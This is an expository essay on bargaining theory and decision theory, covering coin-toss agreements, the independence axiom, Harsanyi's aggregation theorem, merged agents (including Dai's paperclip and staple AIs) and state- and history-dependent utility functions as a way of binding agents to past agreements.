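# History-dependent utility functions as a way to bind agents to past agreements

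## Agreements settled by a coin toss, and agents that maximise expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Usually the number depends only on the outcome. In a history-dependent utility function, it also depends on what happened earlier, such as how a coin landed last week or whether somebody made a promise. Such functions are one possible solution to an old problem in bargaining theory, which is how to make an agent keep an agreement that has turned out badly for it.

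Suppose Alice and Bob both want an indivisible cake, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. If they fight over it, each expects 0.3. If they toss a fair coin and the winner takes the cake, each expects 0.5, so both sign an agreement to toss. Alice wins the toss. Bob now gets 0 if he keeps his word, but he would expect 0.3 from a fight if he could still start one on the old terms.

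Before the coin lands (ex ante, in economists' terms), both parties do better by agreeing than by fighting, but after it lands (ex post), the loser would do better by fighting.

### Why a lottery is on the table at all

The figure of 0.3 is scaled down from a dollar example in Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two parties are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon asks why anyone fights when such splits exist, since both sides would prefer to reach the same final result without paying for the war.

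One possible answer is that some things cannot be divided. Fearon accepted that indivisibility could explain a war in principle but doubted that it explains many, because parties can also pay each other, link one issue to another, or allocate the prize at random. Fearon notes that Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extended the lottery idea and rejected Fearon's concession. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory that only one of them can hold. In a war, A wins with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. The war is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If they instead draw lots with the same odds, they get p and 1 − p, which is more for both whenever fighting destroys anything. (The cake example corresponds to p = 1/2 and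 d = 0.4.) So an indivisible prize never rules out a bargain that both prefer to war, but the states may lack a way to commit themselves to the result. The argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each expects to win the fight, there may be no lottery that both prefer to fighting.

The two models differ in how fighting reduces payoffs, which matters once the coin has landed. In Fearon's model, fighting reduces Bob's payoff by 0.2 whether he wins or loses, so it beats complying only if his chance of winning is above 20 per cent. Giving Alice the cake immediately might push his chance below that. In Powell's model, fighting only shrinks the prize, so Bob does better by fighting if he has any chance of winning, because complying gets him nothing.

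### Expected utility and the independence axiom

The 0.5 that each side expects from the coin is an expected utility: the probability-weighted average of the numbers an agent assigns to the possible outcomes. Decision theorists call any list of outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. If lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

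The numbers come from choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok in between. Suppose Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying every number by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The numbers therefore show only how each agent ranks their own lotteries, and "1 for Alice, 1 for Bob" doesn't imply that the two would enjoy the cake equally.

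John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified averaging utilities in 1944 by proving that an agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Three of these are completeness, transitivity and continuity. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, which rules out infinitely large differences in value.

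The fourth is the independence axiom, and most of the trouble with coin-toss agreements runs through it. Write A ⪯ B for "B is at least as good as A". Then, for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p:

if A ⪯ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ⪯ pB + (1 − p)C.

Mixing the same third prospect into both sides, at the same probability, does not turn the preference round.

*Choice Under Uncertainty*, by Machina, gives the standard defence of this axiom, roughly as follows. Suppose a coin is about to land, and you must choose between A and B now. If it lands tails, you get C whatever you chose, so your choice makes no difference. If it lands heads, you get the option you chose. You are therefore in effect making a plain choice between A and B, and it seems only rational to choose as you would have without the coin.

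Now put Bob in that position. Let C be "Bob wins the toss and takes the cake", A "Bob loses and complies" and B "Bob loses and fights". Bob prefers B to A, 0.3 against 0. By independence he must also prefer, before the toss, the plan "take the cake if I win, fight if I lose" to the plan "take the cake if I win, comply if I lose". And he does, provided that Alice would hand over the cake if she lost: the first plan is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 to him and the second only 0.5. So it is not quite right that Bob changes his mind when the coin lands. An expected-utility maximiser with ordinary preferences about cake had a reason to cheat from the start, and so had Alice. Expected utilities before the toss look like this:

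| | Alice complies if she loses | Alice fights if she loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob complies if he loses** | Bob 0.5, Alice 0.5 | Bob 0.15, Alice 0.65 |
| **Bob fights if he loses** | Bob 0.65, Alice 0.15 | Bob 0.3, Alice 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Alice plans to do, Bob gains 0.15 by planning to fight, and the same goes for her. If both reason this way, the toss decides nothing and they are back at 0.3 each. Before the toss, each wants a deal that binds them both, but signing an agreement does not by itself bind them.

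Not everyone accepts the independence axiom. The best-known evidence against it is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets now pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people take the gamble. Independence forbids this combination, because the only change was to a part that both options share. Yet these people do not seem foolish. They usually explain that they didn't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure, a reason that refers to what else might have happened. Garrabrant, in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*,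 rejects the axiom for a different reason, which concerns couples who want to settle a disagreement fairly.

### Which lottery to sign

Alice and Bob could toss a biased coin as easily as a fair one. If Alice wins with probability p, she expects p and Bob expects 1 − p, and both do better than they would by fighting for any p between 0.3 and 0.7. Bargaining theorists try to narrow this range.

Roth (1977) describes the standard set-up in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. A two-person bargaining problem consists of a set of points in the plane and a point usually called the disagreement point. Each point in the set gives the two parties' utilities from a feasible agreement, and the disagreement point gives their utilities if they agree on nothing. In the cake example, the disagreement point is (0.3, 0.3). The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible results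 in which neither party can gain without the other losing. For the cake, it is the straight line from (1, 0), where Alice gets the cake, to (0, 1), where Bob does. Every point in between is a lottery. Without lotteries, the frontier would consist of only the two endpoints, each worse for one party than fighting.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) allows the parties to mix any two agreements by chance, so they can also reach any expected utilities between those of the two agreements. He remarks that a fair bargain might use "a probability method to decide who is to gain in the end". He then sets four conditions for a reasonable solution. The parties should not settle for a result when another would be better for both. If the situation is symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would pick some agreement from a large set of options, they should still pick it when some of the other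 options are removed. The scale on which anybody measures utility should make no difference. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

For the cake, that means maximising (p − 0.3)(0.7 − p). A fair coin gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while a coin that favours Alice 60 to 40 gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The fair coin is best only because the parties are equally strong. If Alice is the better fighter, so that disagreement is worth 0.5 to her and 0.1 to Bob, the product is largest at p = 0.7. Nash's solution divides the gains from not fighting, but doesn't correct for unequal power.

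Roth showed that replacing the first of Nash's conditions with a weaker-looking one, that bargaining should leave the parties better off than no agreement, gives the same result. None of this addresses whether Bob will hand over the cake, because Nash assumes that two rational people who can see the solution will agree to it and can then carry it out.

### An agent that acts for both

Alice and Bob might not act for themselves. They might hand the matter to a merged agent, a single agent that they set up to act for both of them under an agreed objective. What could that objective be? A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 narrows the options a great deal. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives it three assumptions:

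- The group's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- So does each individual's ranking.
- If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too; and if, in addition, somebody finds it strictly better, so does the group. (This is the strong ex ante Pareto principle.)

The group therefore ranks options by the expected value of a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For two people, the sum is W = a·u(Alice) + b·u(Bob), where a and b are fixed positive weights.

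Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why the group's utility is a sum of individual utilities. A simplified version of their argument compares two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss decides whether Alice and Bob both get a treat or neither does. In the second, exactly one of them gets a treat, and the coin decides who. Each person has a 50 per cent chance of a treat either way, so each is indifferent between the lotteries, and by the Pareto principle the group must be indifferent too. Since the group also maximises expected utility, the average of its utilities W(both) and W(neither) must equal the average of W(Alice only) and W(Bob only). If W(neither) is set to 0, then W(both) = W(Alice only) + W(Bob only).

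The argument uses an outcome in which both get a treat, which is impossible with a single cake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that a theory of value may consider merely possible situations, and that one can prove a version of the theorem without such outcomes, though the weights are then not unique. Harsanyi originally assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever everybody in it is, and under that assumption the weights also need not be positive.

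Philosophers have also attacked the premises. Greaves lists critics who doubt that a group's ranking should obey the expected-utility axioms, and others who reject the Pareto principle for lotteries, for instance because they care about equality in the final result. The doubt about the axioms matters more for Alice and Bob, because a weighted sum can never rank a coin toss strictly above both of its outcomes, which makes it awkward to ask a merged agent for a fair lottery.

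### Holding the loser to the deal

Most ways of making losers keep an agreement, such as courts, work by changing what happens to a loser who refuses. Powell compares the coin toss to binding arbitration, in which both sides of a contract dispute save money by going to an arbitrator instead of a judge, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling or go to the judge anyway.

Without a court, the prospect of future dealings can help enforce agreements. Suppose Alice and Bob face a new cake every week, and after one broken agreement they fight over every later cake. By fighting today Bob gains 0.3, but he loses 0.2 (the difference between 0.5 and 0.3) in every later week. If he values each week at a fraction δ of the week before, he does at least as well by complying when δ ≥ 0.6. Reputation works similarly, except that third parties punish Bob by refusing to deal with him once they hear what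 he did. Both mechanisms fail when the stakes are large enough or the dealings are about to end, and both conditions hold when there is only one cake.

Physical commitment can cover the one-off case. The parties can lock the cake in a box that opens only for the winner, or each can leave a deposit worth more than 0.3 with a third party who will keep it if they fight. These options require an unbreakable box or a third party whom both trust.

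All of these leave Bob wanting the cake as much as ever, but make it harder for him to act on that desire or give him more to lose if he does. If the party that acts is an artificial agent, its builders can instead choose its objective so that, once the coin has landed, the agent prefers to do what the agreement prescribes.

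## Why a fair lottery is hard for a merged agent to keep

Suppose Alice and Bob hand the cake to a merged agent that maximises W = a·u(Alice) + b·u(Bob). Giving the cake to Alice scores a, and giving it to Bob scores b. A lottery that Alice wins with probability p scores pa + (1 − p)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. If a is larger, the agent does best by setting p to 1, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. Bob then gets nothing, when he could have expected 0.3 from a fight, so he won't agree to the merger. Likewise, Alice won't agree if b is larger.

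That leaves equal weights, which give every option the same score. The agent is willing to toss a fair coin, but it has no reason to toss one or to respect the result. Any small difference between the options can then decide who gets the cake. If delivering it to Bob lowers W by 0.01 because he lives further away, Alice gets the cake however the coin lands.

An indifferent agent may still be good enough if nobody can predict which party the small considerations will favor. Say the agent gives the cake to whoever is cheaper to deliver to, and before the merger each party thinks it equally likely to be the cheaper one. Each then expects 0.5, as with a coin, and the agent wants to follow the result. But this works only while Bob stays ignorant. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that would act for all of humanity, drew a comment on this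 point. Bob must be unable to predict the result even if he knows every detail of how the agent works. Otherwise he has reason to study the design, and to try to shut the agent down if he learns he will lose.

### Paperclips and staples

The idea that AIs might merge in this way goes back at least to *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post by Dai (2008). Dai first considered two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but they then have to supervise their managers. Two AIs might avoid most of these problems by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. They would need to check its objective only once, while building it. Dai thought that any society of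 AIs might end up merging into one for this reason.

Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) gave an example where the plan fails. One AI cares only about paperclips and another only about staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or each convert half the universe.

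With equal weights, the merged agent pursues whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If it has a 95 per cent chance of making enough paperclips and a 94 per cent chance of making enough staples, it makes paperclips. A staple maximiser that knows these odds refuses to merge. The parties could put more weight on staples, but as soon as 0.94 times the staple weight exceeds 0.95 times the paperclip weight, the merged agent makes only staples, and the paperclip maximiser refuses. Only one exact ratio of weights leaves the agent indifferent, as it was in the cake example with equal weights.

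Both AIs would accept a merged agent that gave each goal about an even chance. But an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer that lottery to both of its outcomes. Dai therefore concluded that two rational AIs (ones that obey standard decision theory) might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one.

Dai thought each side would insist on a chance close to 50 per cent. That seems too strict, since what a party will accept depends on what it could get by fighting. The discussion of *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* includes a later version of the example, which is Alice and Bob's problem with much higher stakes. Each AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, so both would accept any lottery that gives each of them more than 30 per cent.

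Dai also describes a merger that fails because the parties disagree about facts. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. An attempt would then be worth only 1.35, so the merged agent would try neither. Both AIs can predict this, so they stay separate.

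### Tossing first and merging afterwards

Perhaps the parties could toss the coin first and then build an agent that maximises only the winner's utility. That agent would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. It would not need to value lotteries for their own sake, because the lottery would be over before it existed.

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, argued in March 2025 that whoever loses the toss still has a strong incentive to renege. Ngo also objected more broadly that once Alice and Bob merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, nothing in that agent separately protects the interests of either. This makes merging risky, because in practice they can never think through every situation in advance.

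The strength of the incentive depends on when Alice and Bob toss the coin. If they toss while each still holds their own assets, the loser can refuse to hand them over and is in the same position as Bob after losing the cake. If they hand over their assets first, the loser has no assets left to resist with. But then both have to trust whoever holds the assets to toss a fair coin and build the right agent, so this arrangement amounts to using the locked box or the third party.

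One reply to Ngo is that rational parties will rarely need to flip a coin. They should want a Pareto-optimal result, and every such result maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so they can reach it by building an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with suitable weights.

If we plot Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, all results with the same value of W lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising W means moving this line outwards until it only just touches the feasible set. Since the parties can mix any two agreements by lottery, the frontier never bends inwards, so some line just touches the feasible set at each point on it. Where the frontier curves, the line usually touches it at only one point, so the weights alone determine the result. The parties need a coin only where the frontier is straight and the line has the same slope, because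 the line then touches the whole stretch and the weights don't determine which point on it to choose.

A cake that Alice and Bob can slice is an example of the curved case. Suppose each further bite is worth less than the one before, so that a share x has a utility of √x. With equal weights, the merged agent cuts the cake in half and each party gets a utility of about 0.71, which is better than the 0.5 they would expect from a fair coin toss for the whole cake. If Alice's weight is a and Bob's is b, Alice's share is a²/(a² + b²). Weights of 2 and 1 give her four fifths, and the parties can reach any other division by adjusting the weights. Since the division doesn't depend on a toss, neither party has a bad result to back out of at that stage.

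The mathematics of this reply is right, but it doesn't help with the indivisible cake or the paperclip and staple maximisers, where the frontier is a straight line. It is debatable how often real conflicts are like this. The reply depends on agents with complicated preferences mostly facing curved frontiers, which seems plausible for people. It is less plausible for two agents that each value resources in proportion to how much they get, because dividing a fixed stock between them gives a straight frontier even if the stock is perfectly divisible.

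Ngo also answered that the parties may be unable to build the agent that the frontier requires. For example, if spouses divide decisions between them and can't always confer, some of their choices will clash wastefully. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while giving due weight to the other's interests. Few people would agree to that, because the spouse in charge would have no incentive to keep giving the other's interests that weight. Ngo thinks that most couples, and most countries, would rather keep power divided and accept some inconsistency.

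The weights also don't explain why the parties struck a particular bargain. On a curved frontier, the parties first have to bargain over which point they want, and only then can they work out the weights that lead to it. On a straight frontier, the weights don't even describe the bargain, because equal weights fit a fair toss for the cake and giving Alice the whole cake equally well. In the discussion of *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a critic of tossing the coin before building the agent made a related objection. If two parties can carry out their joint wishes only by using a coin to choose which agent to build, then their joint wishes break the axioms of expected utility, even though the resulting agent obeys them.

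### Atlanta, Boston or California

One could conclude from this that a merged agent shouldn't have to obey the axioms. Garrabrant (2022) takes this view in a series of posts on geometric rationality, Garrabrant's name for a family of methods that includes Nash's bargaining solution. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant uses a story about a married couple to argue for dropping the independence axiom.

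Alice and Bob, now married, are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80 per cent chance of an offer and will hear next week. If he gets it, they will go to California. They have to decide where to live if he doesn't.

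They settle on Atlanta. They reason that Bob already has an 80 per cent chance of getting what he most wants, so it should be Alice's turn in the remaining 20 per cent.

Garrabrant's rule for such choices is to calculate each party's expected utility and then take the geometric average across the parties. For two parties with an equal say, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, so ranking the options by the product gives the same order. As in Nash's solution, each scale needs a meaningful zero, which here can be how each spouse would fare if they failed to agree. Garrabrant gives no utilities for the story, so the ones in this table are illustrative.

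| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Boston | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| California | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| California, else Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.3116 |
| California, else Boston | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.294 |

In the fourth row, Bob's figure is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 and Alice's is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, by 0.27 to 0.07. But when each is combined with the same 80 per cent chance of California, they prefer the plan with Atlanta, by 0.3116 to 0.294. This reversal violates the independence axiom. A merged agent that added the two utilities with equal weights would avoid it, because it would score Boston at 1.2 and Atlanta at 0.8 and so prefer Boston as the fallback however likely the offer was.

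With these numbers, if there is no offer, the couple live in Atlanta only if the chance of an offer was above about 56 per cent. Garrabrant thinks they are right to take that chance into account, because they care about treating each other fairly, and whether Atlanta is fair to Bob depends on the chance he had of something better. A defender of independence would see this as a mistake, because California is no longer an option by the time they are choosing between Atlanta and Boston.

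After the bad news, the couple go to Atlanta without regret and would refuse to pay a penny to switch to Boston. This is updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best at the start, whatever they have since learned. Garrabrant also applies the idea to agreements that nobody made. Suppose the couple accept the job without discussing a fallback, and the funding and the offer disappear overnight. They might reason that they would have chosen Atlanta if they had discussed it beforehand, and so go there. Garrabrant suggests that a single person could treat their own competing desires in the same way.

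The product rule gives a merged agent a reason to toss a coin for the indivisible cake, because a fair toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while giving the cake to either party outright scores 1 × 0 = 0. But the rule alone doesn't make the agent abide by the result. After Alice wins, giving her the cake still scores 0 and another toss still scores 0.25, so an agent that applied the rule afresh would keep tossing and never hand over the cake. To stop, it has to count the first toss as having given Bob his chance.

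### Insurance instead of Atlanta

Some readers of the couple's story objected that Alice and Bob have overlooked a better deal. Moving from Atlanta to Boston raises Bob's utility by 0.8 and lowers Alice's by 0.4. Suppose Bob can pay Alice, and each payment raises her utility by as much as it lowers his. They could then agree that if the job falls through, they will move to Boston and Bob will pay her 0.6. Bob would end up with 0.3 and Alice with 0.9, compared with 0.1 and 0.7 in Atlanta. This insurance contract raises Bob's initial expected utility from 0.82 to 0.86 and Alice's from 0.38 to 0.42, so both do better than if they went to Atlanta for the sake of fairness.

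Garrabrant accepts that if the spouses can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate and settle up with a side payment. But in the story they can't, and Garrabrant made the decision a big one partly for that reason. It is hard to say what Bob could give Alice to make up for living in the wrong city for the rest of her life, particularly if they already share their money.

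This seems a fair defence of the example, though it narrows the cases the example covers. Companies and states can often pay each other, as Fearon pointed out about indivisible prizes. Dai's two AIs would find this harder, because the paperclip maximiser cares only about reaching its 60 per cent, and any payment that left it short of that would be worthless to it.

Insurance also has a commitment problem. If Bob is supposed to pay after the job falls through, he has a reason to withhold the money once they have moved. If he pays in advance, Alice has a reason to take the money and then insist on Atlanta. A side payment can improve the terms of an agreement, but someone still has to keep a promise after learning the outcome.

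### Preferences or a decision rule

Closed Limelike Curves, a pseudonymous forum writer, objects to describing the couple as having preferences. A group may have good reasons to use a procedure that looks irrational, for instance because its members might lie about what they want or lack the time to work out the ideal choice. But such a procedure is a mechanism or collective decision rule, a second-best tool for governing a group, and it lacks basic properties expected of a person's preferences. On this view, the couple are not a counterexample to independence, because the axiom does not apply to decision rules. Closed Limelike Curves adds that Harsanyi showed that only the weighted sum can count as a group's preferences, and notes that the product rule already has good names, such as Nash bargaining.

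These remarks replied to Garrabrant's question about what distinguishes Bob from the couple if Bob can have preferences and the couple can't. The reply leaves part of that question open. If one person may have several kinds of preference to reconcile, as Garrabrant suggests, the line between a person and a group is not sharp.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility, so it cannot show that a group ought to obey them. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes the more practical argument that an AI using anything other than a weighted sum may make a choice that is bad for everyone. That would be a serious defect, but the product rule avoids it, at least in a single choice, because a plan that gives both Alice and Bob a higher expected utility than another also has the higher product. The couple's rule therefore satisfies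 the Pareto principle and violates only the independence axiom.

Still, the objection has some force against Garrabrant's wider claim. A couple can reasonably use the product rule to settle where to live, but this doesn't show that a single agent with a single set of interests may violate independence.

For a merged agent, it matters less whether we call its motivation a preference or a rule. Its builders need it to go to Atlanta when the job falls through, or hand over the cake when the coin toss requires it. The agent may not even have to violate the independence axiom, if the value it assigns to living in Atlanta can depend on whether Bob got the offer.

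## Utility that depends on the state or on the past

Garrabrant's couple violate the independence axiom only if "living in Atlanta" counts as a single outcome with a single value. If they instead distinguish "Atlanta, after Bob missed an 80 per cent chance of California" from "Atlanta, when California was never possible", and do the same for Boston, they can prefer Atlanta in the first case and Boston in the second without violating the axiom. Decision theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether redescribing outcomes in this way makes the axiom too easy to satisfy.

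### From outcomes to histories

The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954. In this theory, a state describes everything relevant that the agent doesn't control, such as how a coin lands. An act f leads to an outcome f(s) in each state s, and the agent ranks acts by

EU(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states. Here utility depends only on the outcome and has the form u(x). Before the toss for the cake, Alice expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, because the cake is worth 1 to her whichever way the coin lands.

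State-dependent utility has the form u(s, x), so the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another:

EU(f) = Σ P(s) u(s, f(s)).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who must buy either lemonade or cocoa for the weekend before knowing the weather. Suppose lemonade has a utility of 10 on a hot day and 2 on a cold one, while cocoa has a utility of 4 on a hot day and 7 on a cold one. If hot and cold are equally likely, the expected utility is 6 for lemonade and 5.5 for cocoa.

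History-dependent utility has the form u(h), where h is a whole sequence of events and actions. An agent with such a function ranks plans rather than single acts. If P(h | π) is the probability that plan π leads to history h, then

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) u(h),

where the sum runs over histories. Suppose a merged agent receives one theatre ticket a month for two months and gives each to Alice (A) or Bob (B). It assigns 1 to the histories AB and BA, and 0 to AA and BB. In the second month, it therefore wants to give the ticket to whoever missed out in the first. Adding up a separate utility for each month can't produce this preference. To prefer AB to AA, the agent would have to value the second ticket more in Bob's hands than in Alice's, and to prefer BA to BB it would need the reverse. (Computer scientists call a reward that depends on earlier events in this way non-Markovian.)

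A history can include states as well as actions, so the other two forms are special cases of utility over histories. Unlike them, it can also depend on the agent's own past conduct. Alice and Bob can't choose how the coin lands, but they can choose whether to promise anything. By the time one of them has to hand over the cake, the toss and the promise are both in the past, and a utility function over histories can depend on either.

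### Dates, changing tastes and what would have happened

Utility can also depend on the date, in the form u(t, x). A person who discounts the future may value a cake next week at 0.9 of a cake today, regardless of what happens in between. Depending on the date isn't enough to make an agent take turns with the two tickets, because the value of giving Bob a ticket may differ between the first month and the second, but it doesn't depend on who got the first ticket.

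Changing tastes are easier to confuse with history-dependent utility. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. The choice is binding. Fernando would like to accept, but he expects that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He has one utility function now and will have another later, and Pettigrew asks which of them, or what mixture, should guide the decision. An agent with history-dependent utility may have the same function throughout. One way to tell the difference is to ask the agent to rank the same two complete histories now and again later. If the ranking changes, its tastes have changed. By this test, Bob's tastes stay the same when he loses the toss, because he always ranked "lose and fight" above "lose and comply".

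A utility function can also depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give the example of a judge who must either release people before trial or set cash bail. In the example, 5/6 of people will avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 will if the judge sets bail. Suppose that a person's behaviour under one decision is statistically independent of their behaviour under the other. Then bail prevents a rearrest in 1/7 of cases (about 14 per cent) and causes one in 5/42 (about 12 per cent). A judge who gives preventing a rearrest half the weight of causing one will choose release, because half of 1/7 is less than 5/42.

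With the same numbers and weights, someone playing Russian roulette would choose a 1/6 chance of death over a 1/7 chance. The statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil used this case to argue that such utilities are nonsensical and violate the axioms of expected utility. Koch and colleagues reply that any utility function can look absurd in the wrong setting. They also prove that the judge's preferences satisfy the axioms if each outcome's description includes what would have happened under the other decision. The preferences can violate the axioms if the description includes only what did happen.

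This differs from history dependence because the same sequence of events can have different values depending on what the alternatives were. The couple's concern for fairness is a borderline case. Bob's 80 per cent chance is a fact about the past, but it matters to them because of what might have happened.

### Why choices don't reveal beliefs

Savage assumed that learning the state never reverses an agent's preference between two outcomes. The lemonade drinker seems to violate this assumption only if "I drink lemonade" is a complete description of an outcome. If the outcomes are "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather", their values can differ without violating it.

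Savage also needed a prize to be worth the same in every state, so that bets would reveal beliefs. If you would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, Savage infers that you think heads is more likely. But the reason might instead be that the prize is worth more to you when the coin lands heads.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives an example adapted from letters between Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She will pay at most $10,000 for it, because she values money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. Given her 10 per cent estimate, that limit implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Someone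 who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would wrongly conclude that she put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent.

A fair coin shows the problem in general. Multiply every utility on heads by 9, and at the same time lower the probability of heads from 50 to 10 per cent. For three bets, the expected utilities are:

| Bet | 50% heads, original utilities | 10% heads, utilities on heads × 9 |
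|---|---|---|
| 1 on heads, 0 on tails | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 on heads, 1 on tails | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 either way | 0.6 | 1.08 |

Each figure in the last column is 1.8 times the figure to its left, so the ranking stays the same. The same holds for any other bet on the coin. In general, replacing the probabilities P(s) with any others, Q(s), and multiplying the utilities in each state by P(s)/Q(s) leaves every expected utility unchanged, as long as neither set gives any state a probability of zero. The identification problem is that nobody who watches only the agent's choices between bets can tell which pair of beliefs and values it has.

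Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that Savage's axioms don't rule out the odd-looking pairs, because the axioms restrict only choices, and the choices are the same. Baccelli also gives a case where neither pair looks odd. Suppose that a dollar will be worth one euro if some event happens and two euros if it doesn't. Someone who values each euro equally and thinks the event has an even chance will value a dollar twice as much if it doesn't happen. An observer who takes euros as the fixed standard of value will infer a probability of 1/2 for the event, while one who takes dollars as the standard will infer 1/3 from the same behaviour.

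Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along." Other theorists have looked for more evidence. The economist Jacques Drèze argued that choices reveal an agent's probabilities only when it can influence which state occurs. If the wife could pay for treatment, the amount she would pay would show how much she cared about her husband's recovery itself. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Schmeidler, Karni and Vind instead ask what the agent would choose if the states had stipulated probabilities, and require its actual preferences to fit the answers. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this method doesn't guarantee a unique result, because the stipulated probabilities are arbitrary. A later approach adds a separate ranking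 of lotteries over combinations of states and prizes. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) shows that this can determine a unique probability measure, at least within a restricted set of states.

Tsakas proposes inferring the wife's belief about her husband's recovery from ordinary bets on something else. Suppose he joins a drug trial without knowing it and has an even chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so bets on the treatment reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose she puts the chance that he had the placebo at 25 per cent if he recovers and 56.25 per cent if he doesn't. These figures average to the known 50 per cent only if she gives him a 20 per cent chance of recovery in the trial. By Bayes' rule, his chance of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 10 per cent. Since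 a placebo changes nothing, this is also the chance of recovery she gave him before the trial.

### Parties who disagree about the odds

Because of the identification problem, Alice and Bob can merge even if they disagree about probabilities. Suppose Alice thinks a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and Bob thinks 50 per cent. Alice's choices would be the same if she agreed with Bob about the coin but valued everything nine times as much on heads as on tails. If they describe her this way, they share a set of probabilities, and the merged agent can maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, with Alice's utilities scaled up on heads.

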